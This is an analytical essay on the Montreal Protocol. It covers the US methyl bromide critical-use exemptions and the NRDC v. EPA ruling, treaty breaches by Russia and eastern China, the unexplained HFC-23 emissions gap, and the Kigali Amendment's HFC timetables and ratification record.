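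*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, describes the first American exemption request. EPA invited applications from users in May 2002, and teams of biologists and economists reviewed them. In February 2003 the United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, spread over sixteen uses. Two expert bodies assessed the request, but the parties could not agree on the exemptions that November. At an extra meeting in March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced or imported and 1,283 had to come from stocks.

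This was a large exemption from the ban. Pesticide Action Network, which campaigns against the gas, says that American use had already fallen to 30 per cent of the 1991 baseline by 2002. The new production allowed for 2005 was close to that level, so the ban at first changed little for American growers as a group. For 2006, the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2004) lists an allowance of 6,898 tonnes of new production and imports for the United States, 59 per cent of the total, compared with 3,225 tonnes for the European Community, 880 for Israel and 581 for Japan.

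The quantities then fell every year. The table combines EPA's figures for the exemptions with its figures for American stocks made before 2005:

| Year | US request (% of baseline) | Approved (% of baseline) | Stocks at end of year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 37 | 9,974 |
| 2006 | 35 | 32 | 7,941 |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 | 6,458 |
| 2008 | 23 | 21 | 4,271 |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 3,064 |
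| 2010 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 1,803 |
| 2011 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 1,249 |
| 2012 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 627 |
| 2013 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 357 |

Over the nine years, the approved amounts total about 160 per cent of the baseline, or roughly nineteen months of US use at the 1991 rate. The parties granted 91 per cent of what the United States requested. Most of the decline therefore came from smaller requests rather than refusals, though the prospect of review may have kept the requests down. By 2016, only California strawberry growers and producers of dry cured pork had critical-use exemptions in the United States. EPA still accepts applications every September.

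Total use fell less steeply than these exemptions. According to North Carolina's Department of Environmental Quality, methyl bromide use on crops fell by seven-eighths, from about 60 million pounds in 1998 to 7.5 million (about 3,400 tonnes) in 2013. Stocks fell by only 270 tonnes in 2013, so much of the remaining use probably came under a separate exemption for quarantine and for treating goods before export.

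### Whether the decisions are law in American courts

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued EPA over the 2005 exemption. Under the parties' conditions for the exemption, a government could allow new production only if stocks were insufficient and it had taken all feasible steps to reduce the need for the gas. NRDC complained that EPA had authorised the full 7,659 tonnes without subtracting the available stocks, had let other users buy from those stocks, and had never checked whether 8,942 tonnes was the smallest feasible amount. The companies that make and import all of the country's methyl bromide joined the case on EPA's side, according to their law firm, Wiley Rein & Fielding (2006).

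The court first had to decide whether NRDC's members had suffered enough harm to sue. NRDC's expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts. EPA put a person's lifetime risk of a non-fatal skin cancer from the exemption at 1 in 129,000, and the industry put it at 1 in 200,000. The court originally dismissed the case because it considered the yearly risk trivial, but on rehearing it accepted that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members could be expected to develop cancer because of the exemption, and allowed the case to proceed.

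NRDC then lost on the main question. The judges held that the parties' decisions are not "law" under the Clean Air Act, the statute that carries out the Protocol in the United States, and that federal courts cannot enforce them. They gave several reasons:

- If the decisions were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's approval. Either would raise serious constitutional problems.
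- The treaty says only that the parties will agree on critical uses, which the court called an "agreement to agree". The conditions fill a gap in the treaty and do not interpret its words.
- The other parties had not started the non-compliance procedure against the United States or told it to change its approach.

As an example, the court imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think they had changed American law.

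Congress had defined the Protocol to include adjustments, so they have a basis in American law that ordinary decisions lack. But the court's worry about delegation seems to apply to adjustments too, because the parties make them after ratification and without the Senate. The court did not have to decide this, since both sides agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. Congress had been more cautious about methyl bromide than about other chemicals. In 1998 it told EPA to follow the treaty's phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October of that year and to be no stricter. Any later tightening by the parties would have needed a new law to take effect in the United States.

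Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) noted that most commentators had concentrated on the constitutional question, and asked whether such decisions are really only political commitments. That doubt is reasonable, because a decision can bind a government under international law even if no domestic court will enforce it. In practice, though, EPA used the decision as permission for a certain tonnage, while nobody could use an American court to enforce its conditions. Only the other parties could have insisted on them, and when they approved exemptions for 2006 they just asked each country to renew its commitment.

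### Were the exemptions worth it?

Without an exemption, the United States, the largest user of methyl bromide, would probably have stayed in the treaty and broken it. Congress had already shown that it would not let American rules become stricter than the treaty's. An open breach by the Multilateral Fund's largest contributor would have made it much harder to press others to comply. Supporters can argue that exemptions kept the United States from leaving, but the court's account shows no sign that it threatened to, and leaving to protect tomato growers would have put its trade in every other controlled substance at risk.

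The exemption may also have made the 2005 deadline possible. Governments agreed to the deadline in 1997, before they knew whether every crop would have a substitute, and the exemption allowed them to take that risk. A later deadline without exemptions would have given extra time to all growers, including those who could switch easily.

Critics see the exemptions as a reward for lobbying. Pesticide Action Network says that the Bush administration pressed for them mainly on behalf of growers such as Florida's tomato farmers. The test encouraged this lobbying, because any large group of growers could plausibly claim that losing a cheap pesticide would disrupt its market, and yearly applications gave the industry a reason to keep lobbying. The exemptions also meant that growers who had paid to switch early had to compete with others who still had methyl bromide.

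The steady decline in the exemptions favours their supporters. The quantities fell by 94 per cent in eight years, whereas a successful lobby would presumably have tried to keep them up. But the critics are right about the stocks. EPA did not disclose their size during the case, but its later figures show that the United States had 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004, more than the total approved for critical uses in 2005. In principle, American growers could have got through the first year of the ban without any new production, although they would then have had only about 4,000 tonnes left for 2006.

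## Breaches by members: Russia, eastern China and HFC-23

The American judges in the methyl bromide case noted that the other parties had not started the treaty's noncompliance procedure against the United States. That procedure is much gentler than the ban on trade with nonparties, which applies automatically. A party that breaks the rules keeps its trade, its vote and any aid until the other parties decide otherwise, and they usually begin by offering help.

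### How the noncompliance procedure works

The United States proposed a detailed procedure late in the 1987 talks, but some Europeans took it for a tactic to clutter the agenda, according to Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*. Negotiators put the question off. The parties adopted an interim version in 1990 and a fuller one in 1992. Under the revised text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a case can start in three ways:

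- A party sends the Secretariat a complaint about another party, with supporting information. The accused party has three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances require it, but the case must go forward within six months of the complaint.
- The Secretariat notices a possible breach while preparing its reports and asks the party to explain. If three months of silence or diplomacy settle nothing, it informs the Implementation Committee and the meeting of the parties.
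- A party reports itself because it cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts".

Governments do use the last route. In 2025 Israel reported that it had consumed 4.33 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, against a limit of 1.6, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of implementation committee recommendations*.

The Implementation Committee has ten members, whom the parties elect for two years, taking geographical balance into account. It examines the facts and causes of each case and seeks an "amicable solution". It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it, and a party involved in a case may not help write the recommendation. The Committee cannot impose anything itself, so it reports to the meeting of the parties, which decides what to do.

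The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists what the meeting might do. It can provide assistance, including money and technology; issue a caution; or suspend a party's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade, produce and receive funding. The list is only indicative, and no breach triggers any of these measures automatically.

In its first years the Committee dealt mostly with governments that had not reported their data. By late 1995 it had invited 16 persistent offenders to explain themselves. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought some data or sent it shortly beforehand. Threats to cut funding worked faster. Victor reports that threatening to end Mauritania's support from the Multilateral Fund had almost immediate results.

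Reporting was still poor. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995) shows that only 82 of the 126 parties that owed data for 1993 had supplied it. At that meeting the parties agreed to consider a much harsher system, in which a country could trade controlled substances only with parties that had reported their data and demonstrated compliance, but they never adopted it. Based on the 1993 figures, it would have excluded at least 44 parties from this trade, more than a third of those that owed data.

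Victor attributes the mild procedure partly to the deep cuts, because governments that doubted they could meet strict limits did not want a strong body to judge them. He thinks other treaties could combine deep cuts with a mild procedure, and often must.

### Russia misses the 1996 deadline

The first formal cases came from former communist countries. The Soviet Union had joined the Protocol in 1988 as a richer party, with no grace period and no claim on the Multilateral Fund, and Russia inherited most of its chemical industry. In 1990 Russian plants made about 110,000 of the Soviet Union's 125,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances.

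Russia met its limits until the end of 1995, but it admitted this was because its economy had collapsed. It had changed little about how its factories worked, and it was supposed to stop making and using CFCs altogether from 1 January 1996. In October 1994 it warned the other parties that it might miss that deadline. In May 1995 it made a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. The Committee treated the statement as a self-report, although Russia had not called it that.

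Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, follows the legal argument that came next. Russia wanted up to five more years, no new limits on its exports, and money. It gave several reasons:

- The Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol. This was true of the original treaty, but Russia itself had ratified the London Amendment in January 1992.
- The Soviet collapse was *force majeure*, an event outside a state's control that excuses it from a duty. No court or treaty body ruled on this, and lawyers disagreed about whether the doctrine would apply.
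- Newer treaties on climate and biodiversity gave former communist countries more flexibility. They did, but they could not change what Russia owed under the Protocol.

Werksman concludes that Russia raised the first two points to win sympathy, since it never tried to leave the treaty. Its complaint about fairness was stronger, because Russia was by some measures poorer than Brazil, yet Brazil could draw on the Multilateral Fund while Russia owed the Fund more than $54 million. Russia weakened this complaint somewhat by applying at the same time to join the OECD, a group of rich countries.

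The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel told the parties that refusing to help Russia might end its CFC use sooner, by driving the companies that depended on CFCs out of business. But refusing would also eliminate thousands of jobs across the region and break with how the parties had treated others in difficulty. The head of the panel's working group expected Russia to be up to four years late without aid.

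The parties settled the matter in Vienna in December 1995, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*. They gave Russia no new deadline but accepted that it would be in breach from 1996. They recommended international aid, on condition that Russia reported its progress every year and settled any questions with the Committee before the money was paid out. They also allowed Russia to export controlled substances to the richer parties within the Commonwealth of Independent States, the group of former Soviet republics, as long as Russia made sure nobody resold them to other parties.

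The wording on exports permits some sales but never expressly forbids the rest, so it bans sales to developing countries only by implication. Some of those countries competed with Russia to supply CFCs to the developing world and had pressed for tighter limits than the Committee proposed.

Russia objected strongly. It read the list of measures as a sequence, from aid to cautions to trade limits, and accused the parties of skipping to the last step. Nothing in the list requires that order. A stronger objection, which Werksman thinks Russia could have made, was that it had not yet breached any obligation. The deadline was still more than three weeks away, and according to the decision, Russia had complied in 1995.

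Russia also demanded a vote and did not get one. The Secretariat explained that, by the practice of these meetings, a decision still passed by consensus if only one party objected. Werksman calls this "consensus minus one". The parties had passed a decision this way only once before, when Japan had a technical reservation about the Fund's legal status, and never when the objector was the subject of the decision.

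### Aid in instalments and the end of Russian production

Russia protested but cooperated. By February 1996 it had told the Secretariat that it was restricting exports to developing countries and introducing licences to prevent resale. If it had left the Protocol, it would have faced the full ban on trade with nonparties and lost the aid.

That aid came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects through the World Bank and two UN agencies. The GEF helped former communist countries that could not use the Multilateral Fund, and it divided its money for Russia into three instalments. An early grant of $8.6 million, with $5.6 million from the company concerned, was meant to replace CFCs in spray cans and remove about a tenth of Russia's 1992 consumption. The GEF approved the second instalment on condition that the Ozone Secretariat received satisfactory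 answers to the Committee's questions. Werksman expected this money to matter more than the vague trade limits. That seems right, because Russia badly needed the payments and they could stop at any point.

In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25*, from 1996, the parties formally recorded that Russia was in breach and kept the aid conditional. Two years later, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* put Russia's CFC consumption at 20,990 weighted tonnes in 1995 and 12,345 in 1996, when it should have been zero. The 1996 breach was large, equal to about a quarter of the CFCs that China made legally in 1997. But Russia was ahead of its own plan, producing 16,770 tonnes of CFCs in 1996 when the plan allowed 28,000.

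In October 1998 Russia and a group of donors agreed on a "Special Initiative" to close the country's CFC and halon factories. Russia promised to cut its CFC consumption to 6,280 tonnes in 1999 and to end production of CFCs and halons by 1 June 2000. A progress report in the World Bank's *Russian Federation Ozone Depleting Substances Consumption Phase-out Project* includes the prospectus for donors and the Russian government resolutions banning production.

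While Russia kept to these promises, the parties would treat it like a "Party in good standing", even though it was still breaking the treaty. If it failed, they would consider suspending its rights, possibly by using Article 4 to stop the trade that sustained the breach. A member would then have been treated much like an outsider. The parties did not take that step. The plants stopped production in December 2000, about six months after the promised date and nearly five years after the treaty's deadline.

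It is hard to say how much of this the procedure achieved, because Russia's output was falling anyway and donors paid for the closures. But the weak economy could not have guaranteed that the plants stayed shut once demand recovered.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

Russia had announced its breach in advance. The next serious one came to light because scientists were measuring the air.

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to blow insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, and from 2010 the treaty banned production everywhere except for exempted uses. Old foam still leaks the gas, so some emissions were bound to continue, but they should have been shrinking.

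Scientists can estimate the world's emissions of a gas from the change in the amount in the air. In round numbers, suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and sunlight destroys 2 per cent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, every year. If the total falls by 45,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been 55,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 32,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 68,000 tonnes.

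In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. Shifts in air circulation can cause some of this slowdown, so they looked for other evidence. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a new source in the north, and at a station in Hawaii the gas tended to arrive with other pollutants from East Asia. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter. The most likely explanation was new production, though no government had reported any.

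The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, looked for the users of CFC-11. That July it reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to blowing foam with the chemical, which was cheap and worked well.

Locating the emissions took another year. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When CFC-11 levels jumped, they used weather models to work out where the air had come from. In May 2019 they reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, give or take 3,000 tonnes. The increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody could locate the rest with confidence, because large parts of the world were out of range of any suitable station.

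China promised strict enforcement and sent inspectors to foam makers and chemical plants in 2018. They found some illegal production but reported seizing only a few dozen tonnes of CFC-11, a tiny amount next to what the air measurements implied. Either most of the producers had already closed or the inspectors had missed them.

Two papers in *Nature* in February 2021 reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that those from eastern China were back to their pre-2013 level. China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the global drop, with a wide margin of error. Illegal production may have left as much as 112,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 in the region's foam and equipment. Foam releases its gas over decades, so some of the damage is still to come.

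The parties' formal response was cautious. At Quito in November 2018 they expressed concern and asked their expert panels for reports and governments for information. They never adopted a decision finding China in breach.

The reason for some of this caution is legal. The Protocol limits the production and consumption of CFC-11, not its emissions, so the measured emissions were strong evidence of a breach but not themselves a breach. China's official figures showed no illegal production, and nobody could prove from air measurements which factory had made the gas or whether the government knew. Still, an unfounded accusation would not explain why emissions fell so steeply within a year or so of the first report. Most likely, the publicity led the Chinese authorities to act, or frightened the producers, or both.

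### The missing HFC-23

The other discrepancy is still unexplained. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that factories also use as a raw material for plastics. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, describes HFC-23 as the longest-lived and most potent greenhouse gas among the HFCs. States that have ratified the 2016 amendment on HFCs must destroy, "to the extent practicable", the HFC-23 their plants generate.

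The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates HFC-23 emissions from what factories produce and what governments say they destroy, while the Scientific Assessment Panel uses measurements of the air. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) reports a difference of 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes between the two estimates. The treaty counts a tonne of HFC-23 as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the missing gas is equivalent to 142 to 197 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

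The panels were confident in their methods and had found no new industry or other source that could explain the gap. The technology panel did note that the gap widened at about the time a market for HFC-23 credits ended. Until 2015, companies could sell credits for destroying the gas under a UN climate scheme. Burning it costs money, so a factory that had lost those payments would have had a reason to release it instead. The link is speculative, as the panel stressed, but the incentive is clear enough that someone should check.

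When the parties met in Nairobi in November 2025, one delegation wanted the panels to report in more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China "that began around 2015". Delegates disagreed strongly about whether a decision should name a region, and they eventually removed the wording. Some also asked what another round of updated reports would achieve.

The parties nevertheless invited countries with HCFC-22 plants to look into their own sources and, if they had not already done so, to explain how they estimate their emissions. Both steps were voluntary. A year later in Kigali, the gap remained. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties encouraged governments to share emissions estimates based on air measurements, again on a voluntary basis, and asked the science panel for more analysis.

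The HFC-23 emissions are therefore a suspected breach with no named offender. Some of the gas could come from an unidentified source, or from a state that has not ratified the 2016 amendment and has no duty to destroy it. Tracing the global CFC-11 anomaly to two provinces took about a year. The HFC-23 gap has lasted about a decade, with a region already under discussion, and the parties have not agreed to mention it.

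### Stations and licences

More stations would make it easier to find where such emissions come from. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* notes that the parties have been discussing the gaps in the global network for several years. By 2025 their advisers had identified ten locations where measurements would be useful. In Nairobi the parties asked the Secretariat to keep evaluating possible sites and prepare for the next steps with interested countries. They gave it $100,000 for 2026, as an exception, and asked the Multilateral Fund's committee to consider paying for pilot projects.

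Most of the unmonitored regions are in the global South. In Kigali, delegates discussed who would govern the monitoring stations, pay for them, share the data and be liable if something went wrong. They could not agree on issues including the working arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision.

A government could reasonably hesitate to host a monitoring station, since it would take on a long-term expense to produce evidence that might embarrass it or a neighbour. The stations on Jeju and Hateruma were useful because they are downwind of China and outside its control.

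Talks on licensing, data reporting and illegal trade also failed in Kigali, even though the proposals included optional tools. The objections were similar to those raised in Nairobi, where several delegates had complained about the growing burden of reporting and opposed linking licensing systems to compliance, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The parties will return to the subject in 2027.

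Routine reporting, by contrast, is now nearly complete. By the end of October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had submitted their data for 2024. But the data can still be wrong, and missing reports were not the problem with either CFC-11 or HFC-23.

### Would automatic penalties have worked better?

Defenders of the procedure can point out that Russia stayed in the treaty and closed its plants, and that emissions from eastern China fell without any sanction. An automatic trade ban on Russia in 1996 might have done harm, because at least twenty countries in the region depended on Russia for supplies. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel warned that cutting them off could push buyers to the black market or encourage nonparties such as Tajikistan to restart idle factories. Forcing out a country that says it wants to comply also removes whatever influence other members have over it.

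Critics can reply that a government that expects patience and money has less reason to prepare. Russia had known since 1992 that its deadline was 1996 and, when it came, promised to do better and asked for funds. The Chinese producers had several profitable years. DeSombre recalls a Friends of the Earth representative complaining in the mid-1990s that no model of the ozone layer's recovery allowed for smuggling or for "large countries that don't comply". Discretion may also favour powerful countries. The parties overrode Russia when it was poor and isolated, but thirty years later they would not name eastern China in a request for information.

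The critics are right that members were treated unequally, but automatic penalties would not have fixed this. Penalties triggered by governments' own figures would have hit Russia, which admitted its breach, and missed the places where the figures were wrong. They would also have given governments a good reason to stop reporting their own breaches. Penalties triggered by atmospheric measurements would have required the parties to impose sanctions based on estimates such as 7,000 tonnes, plus or minus 3,000, and only in the few regions where such estimates are possible.

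Better detection would help under either system. Once researchers could say roughly where the CFC-11 was coming from, exposure seems to have been enough, or nearly enough, to stop the emissions. For HFC-23, the parties have neither a penalty nor an agreed culprit, and identifying the culprit is more urgent, so the failure to agree on monitoring stations in Kigali is more worrying than the lack of fixed penalties.

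## The Kigali Amendment on HFCs, 2016 to 2026

In October 2016, after an all-night session in Kigali, the parties added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the treaty's controls. HFCs warm the climate but do not destroy ozone, so the Kigali Amendment applied the Protocol's devices to a second problem. It kept the later deadlines for developing countries, the Multilateral Fund and the power to adjust cuts later, but it postponed the ban on trade with nonparties until 2033. It therefore comes closest to testing how the other devices work without the ban.

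### Why an ozone treaty controls HFCs

The Protocol had created much of the HFC problem, because manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners turned to HFCs as the treaty phased out CFCs and HCFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a tenth-anniversary briefing, says that by 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. It also says that without the amendment, yearly emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

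The existing climate convention deals with emissions, but the Secretariat argues that limits on production and consumption suited HFCs better because substitutes existed for many uses. The legal case for using an ozone treaty is less obvious. It relies on the Vienna Convention's duty to protect people and the environment from harm, which the Secretariat reads as covering changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The amendment also leaves HFCs within the climate convention, so both treaties cover them.

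The parties could not add a new group of chemicals by adjustment, so they needed an amendment and every state had to decide whether to ratify it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) traces the first proposal to Micronesia and Mauritius in 2009. By 2016 there were four rival proposals, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had compared what each would achieve in developing countries by 2050:

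| Proposal | Emissions avoided (billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Cost to the Fund ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 75.9 | 3.4–5.3 |
| Island states | 74.9 | 4.6–7.0 |
| European Union | 53.3 | 5.6–8.5 |
| India | 26.1 | 9.3–14.2 |

India's plan would have delivered about a third of the benefit of the North American plan at nearly three times the cost. Presumably this is because a longer wait gives companies time to build more HFC factories, which the Fund then has to pay to convert.

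### The timetables

The treaty measures HFCs in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on their effect on the climate over a century, so a country can make cuts by switching to less potent gases. R-410A, a common refrigerant for air conditioners, is half HFC-32 (675 times as potent as carbon dioxide) and half HFC-125 (3,500 times). A hundred tonnes of R-410A count as 50 × 675 + 50 × 3,500 = 208,750 tonnes. A hundred tonnes of pure HFC-32 count as 67,500 tonnes, which is 68 per cent less.

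The amendment, which Britain printed as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), sets three main timetables. Each baseline combines average HFC consumption in certain years with a share of the country's older baseline for HCFCs:

| | Richer parties | Most Article 5 parties | Ten Article 5 parties with hot climates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC years in the baseline | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
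| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| First limit (% of baseline) | 90 from 2019 | 100 from 2024 | 100 from 2028 |
| Second limit | 60 from 2024 | 90 from 2029 | 90 from 2032 |
| Third limit | 30 from 2029 | 70 from 2035 | 80 from 2037 |
| Fourth limit | 20 from 2034 | 50 from 2040 | 70 from 2042 |
| Final limit | 15 from 2036 | 20 from 2045 | 15 from 2047 |

The ten countries in the last column are Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan follow the richer parties' timetable, but with a higher baseline and smaller early cuts. None of the timetables requires a complete phase-out of HFCs.

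China explained during the talks that developing countries held very different positions, and that two baselines would let each choose the one that suited it. Canada complained that it was hard to negotiate without knowing which countries would choose which baseline. Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia wanted the freeze to start in 2025, a year later, but accepted 2024 and asked the meeting to record their preference.

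The HCFC share makes the limits generous. Countries were still replacing HCFCs with HFCs, so a limit based only on past HFC use might have left them short of refrigerant. But EIA (2026) calculates that developing countries on the main timetable used an average of 41 per cent of their HCFC baseline in 2020–22, well below the 65 per cent in the formula.

The parties also repeated a weakness of the CFC rules by basing developing countries' limits on years that were still to come. Suppose one of the ten hot countries consumes an extra tonne in 2024. Its baseline rises by a third of a tonne, and the timetable then entitles it to the following:

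- 2028 to 2031: 4 years at 100 per cent;
- 2032 to 2036: 5 years at 90 per cent;
- 2037 to 2041: 5 years at 80 per cent;
- 2042 to 2046: 5 years at 70 per cent.

That adds up to 16 full years' worth, or 16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3 extra tonnes by the end of 2046. The same tactic yielded only about 2.3 tonnes with CFCs because their limits fell faster.

The United Arab Emirates reported HFC consumption equivalent to 149 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, the first of its baseline years. According to EIA, this was second only to China among developing countries and over 20 per cent more than India and Brazil combined. The figure may reflect real demand in a hot country, or gas that traders had imported and not yet re-exported. It is also consistent with importers trying to secure a high baseline.

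### The exemption for very hot countries

Some substitutes available in 2016 worked less well in extreme heat. In response, the parties gave ten countries a later timetable and added a separate exemption for particular equipment. A country qualifies for the exemption if, over ten consecutive years, it has averaged at least two months a year with a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C.

The exemption covers three kinds of air conditioner: multi-split units, split ducted units and self-contained ducted units for commercial buildings. A qualifying country can delay the freeze and the first controls on HFCs for these uses by an initial four years if no suitable alternative exists. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia could add this delay to their later timetable. The Central African Republic and Mauritania, which follow the main timetable, could also use the exemption. The International Institute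 of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025* reports that no country had made full use of the exemption by the end of that year. The limits are so generous that few countries can have needed it yet.

### Why the trade ban waits until 2033

From 1 January 2033, each party must stop importing HFCs from nonparties and exporting HFCs to them. If fewer than seventy states had ratified the amendment in time, the ban would have started ninety days after the seventieth ratification. Montenegro became the seventieth state to ratify in April 2019, according to the dates in the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025). This count excludes the European Union, whose ratification does not count separately. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Amendement au Protocole de Montréal* now gives 2033 without any condition.

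The ban will be narrower than the one on CFCs. It covers the gases themselves, but the amendment does not require parties to list and ban goods that contain them, so a nonparty could still sell air conditioners filled with HFCs to parties. A country with appliance exports to protect, like South Korea in 1992, would therefore have less to fear. Nonparties that comply will be exempt, as usual.

On the last morning in Kigali, China said it understood that the ban should start five years after the controls took effect for developing countries. India and the United States agreed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The last group of developing countries faces a freeze in 2028, which would put the start of the ban in 2033.

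The Bulletin gives the formula but no reason for it. Fairness is probably one reason, since it would be odd to cut off a country for rejecting limits that would not yet have applied to it as a member. An early ban would also have discouraged ratification. *Global HFC phase-down enters into force* (Cooling Post, 2019) noted that the two largest producers and consumers, the United States and China, had not joined when the amendment took effect on 1 January 2019. If the ban had started that day, members would have had to stop buying HFCs from both countries. A small country that imported its refrigerant would have had good reason to delay ratifying until they joined.

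China's ratification left out Hong Kong, which may revive a problem the parties once faced with Taiwan. Hong Kong is a trading port that cannot join on its own, so unless China extends its ratification, the parties will have to decide by 2033 whether the trade ban applies there.

### Who joined, and when

The amendment needed only twenty ratifications to take effect, from countries of any size. The original Protocol had required states with two-thirds of world consumption, so countries that ratified Kigali early had much less assurance that the large users would follow. The Ozone Secretariat's dates give the totals up to 2024, and the later figures add those of the International Institute of Refrigeration and allAfrica:

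| Year | New ratifications | Total | Among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23 | 23 | Germany, United Kingdom |
| 2018 | 42 | 65 | Japan, Mexico |
| 2019 | 26 | 91 | South Africa, Viet Nam |
| 2020 | 21 | 112 | Russia |
| 2021 | 17 | 129 | China (17 June), India (27 September) |
| 2022 | 17 | 146 | United States (31 October), Brazil |
| 2023 | 9 | 155 | South Korea |
| 2024 | 8 | 163 | United Arab Emirates |
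| 2025 | 9 | 172 | Saudi Arabia, Pakistan |
| 2026, to 18 November | 4 | 176 | |

The total stood at 169 at the end of October 2025 and 175 a year later, when the members had over 92 per cent of the world's population. allAfrica names the 22 parties to the Protocol that were still outside in mid-November 2026:

- in Africa, Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan;
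- in the Middle East, Iran, Iraq, Qatar, the State of Palestine and Yemen;
- elsewhere in Asia, Afghanistan, Kazakhstan, Myanmar, Timor-Leste and Uzbekistan;
- in Europe, Monaco and Ukraine;
- in the Caribbean and South America, Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Guyana, Jamaica and Suriname.

Several of these governments are fighting wars or barely control their territory, so ratifying a treaty on refrigerants is unlikely to be a priority. Iran, Iraq and Qatar belong to the group whose limits start in 2028. The other seven members of that group have joined, six of them since April 2024. For now the parties can do little more than urge all remaining states to ratify, as they did in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025).

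### What brought them in

All 176 parties to the Kigali Amendment joined while no ban on HFC trade was in force, which counts against the view that a treaty needs such a ban to attract members. Seven years after the Kigali meeting, 155 of the Protocol's 198 parties, or 78 per cent, had ratified the amendment. By the OECD's count, 71 per cent had ratified the London Amendment seven years after the London meeting, even though a trade ban on its new chemicals had begun in 1993. The comparison is rough, because countries were still joining the Protocol itself in the 1990s and many had only just set up ozone offices.

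The 2033 trade ban cannot explain why so many states joined so early. A ratification takes effect after ninety days, so a state that cared only about the ban could wait until the autumn of 2032. Yet 65 parties ratified at least fourteen years before the ban, and the pace then slowed. Some governments may still have joined early because of the ban, since a company planning an air-conditioner factory wants to know that it can buy refrigerant for decades, and a government that expects to join eventually may see no point in waiting. If the ban is the main motive for the remaining states, they should join in a rush around 2031 or 2032.

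Money is a better explanation for many developing countries. A country outside the amendment has no HFC controls to comply with, so its claim to the Fund's money for HFCs is weak at best. The July draft of the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the Fund also spent $18.7 million on preparations in 141 developing countries, including support for ratification. That is about $133,000 per country, a useful sum for a small environment ministry.

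Money does not fully explain which countries ratified, though. The richer parties pay for the Fund, so its grants cannot have drawn them in. South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates count as developing countries but ask for no grants, according to EIA, and all three ratified. Countries also joined before they knew the funding terms. The Ozone Secretariat records that the Fund's committee agreed its cost guidelines for HFCs only at its 95th meeting. By that meeting, in December 2024, 163 parties had already ratified. And since only six developing countries did not receive the preparation money, at least a dozen of the 22 holdouts must have received it and still not joined.

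The evidence best fits the view that joining was easy. A developing country that ratified in 2018 faced no HFC limit for six years, and the limit that followed was usually above its actual use. It already had an ozone office and a licensing system, and it could expect the Fund to cover much of the later cost. Richer countries faced harder terms and had to start cutting in 2019, but many of them had pushed for the amendment, and their manufacturers were investing in substitutes.

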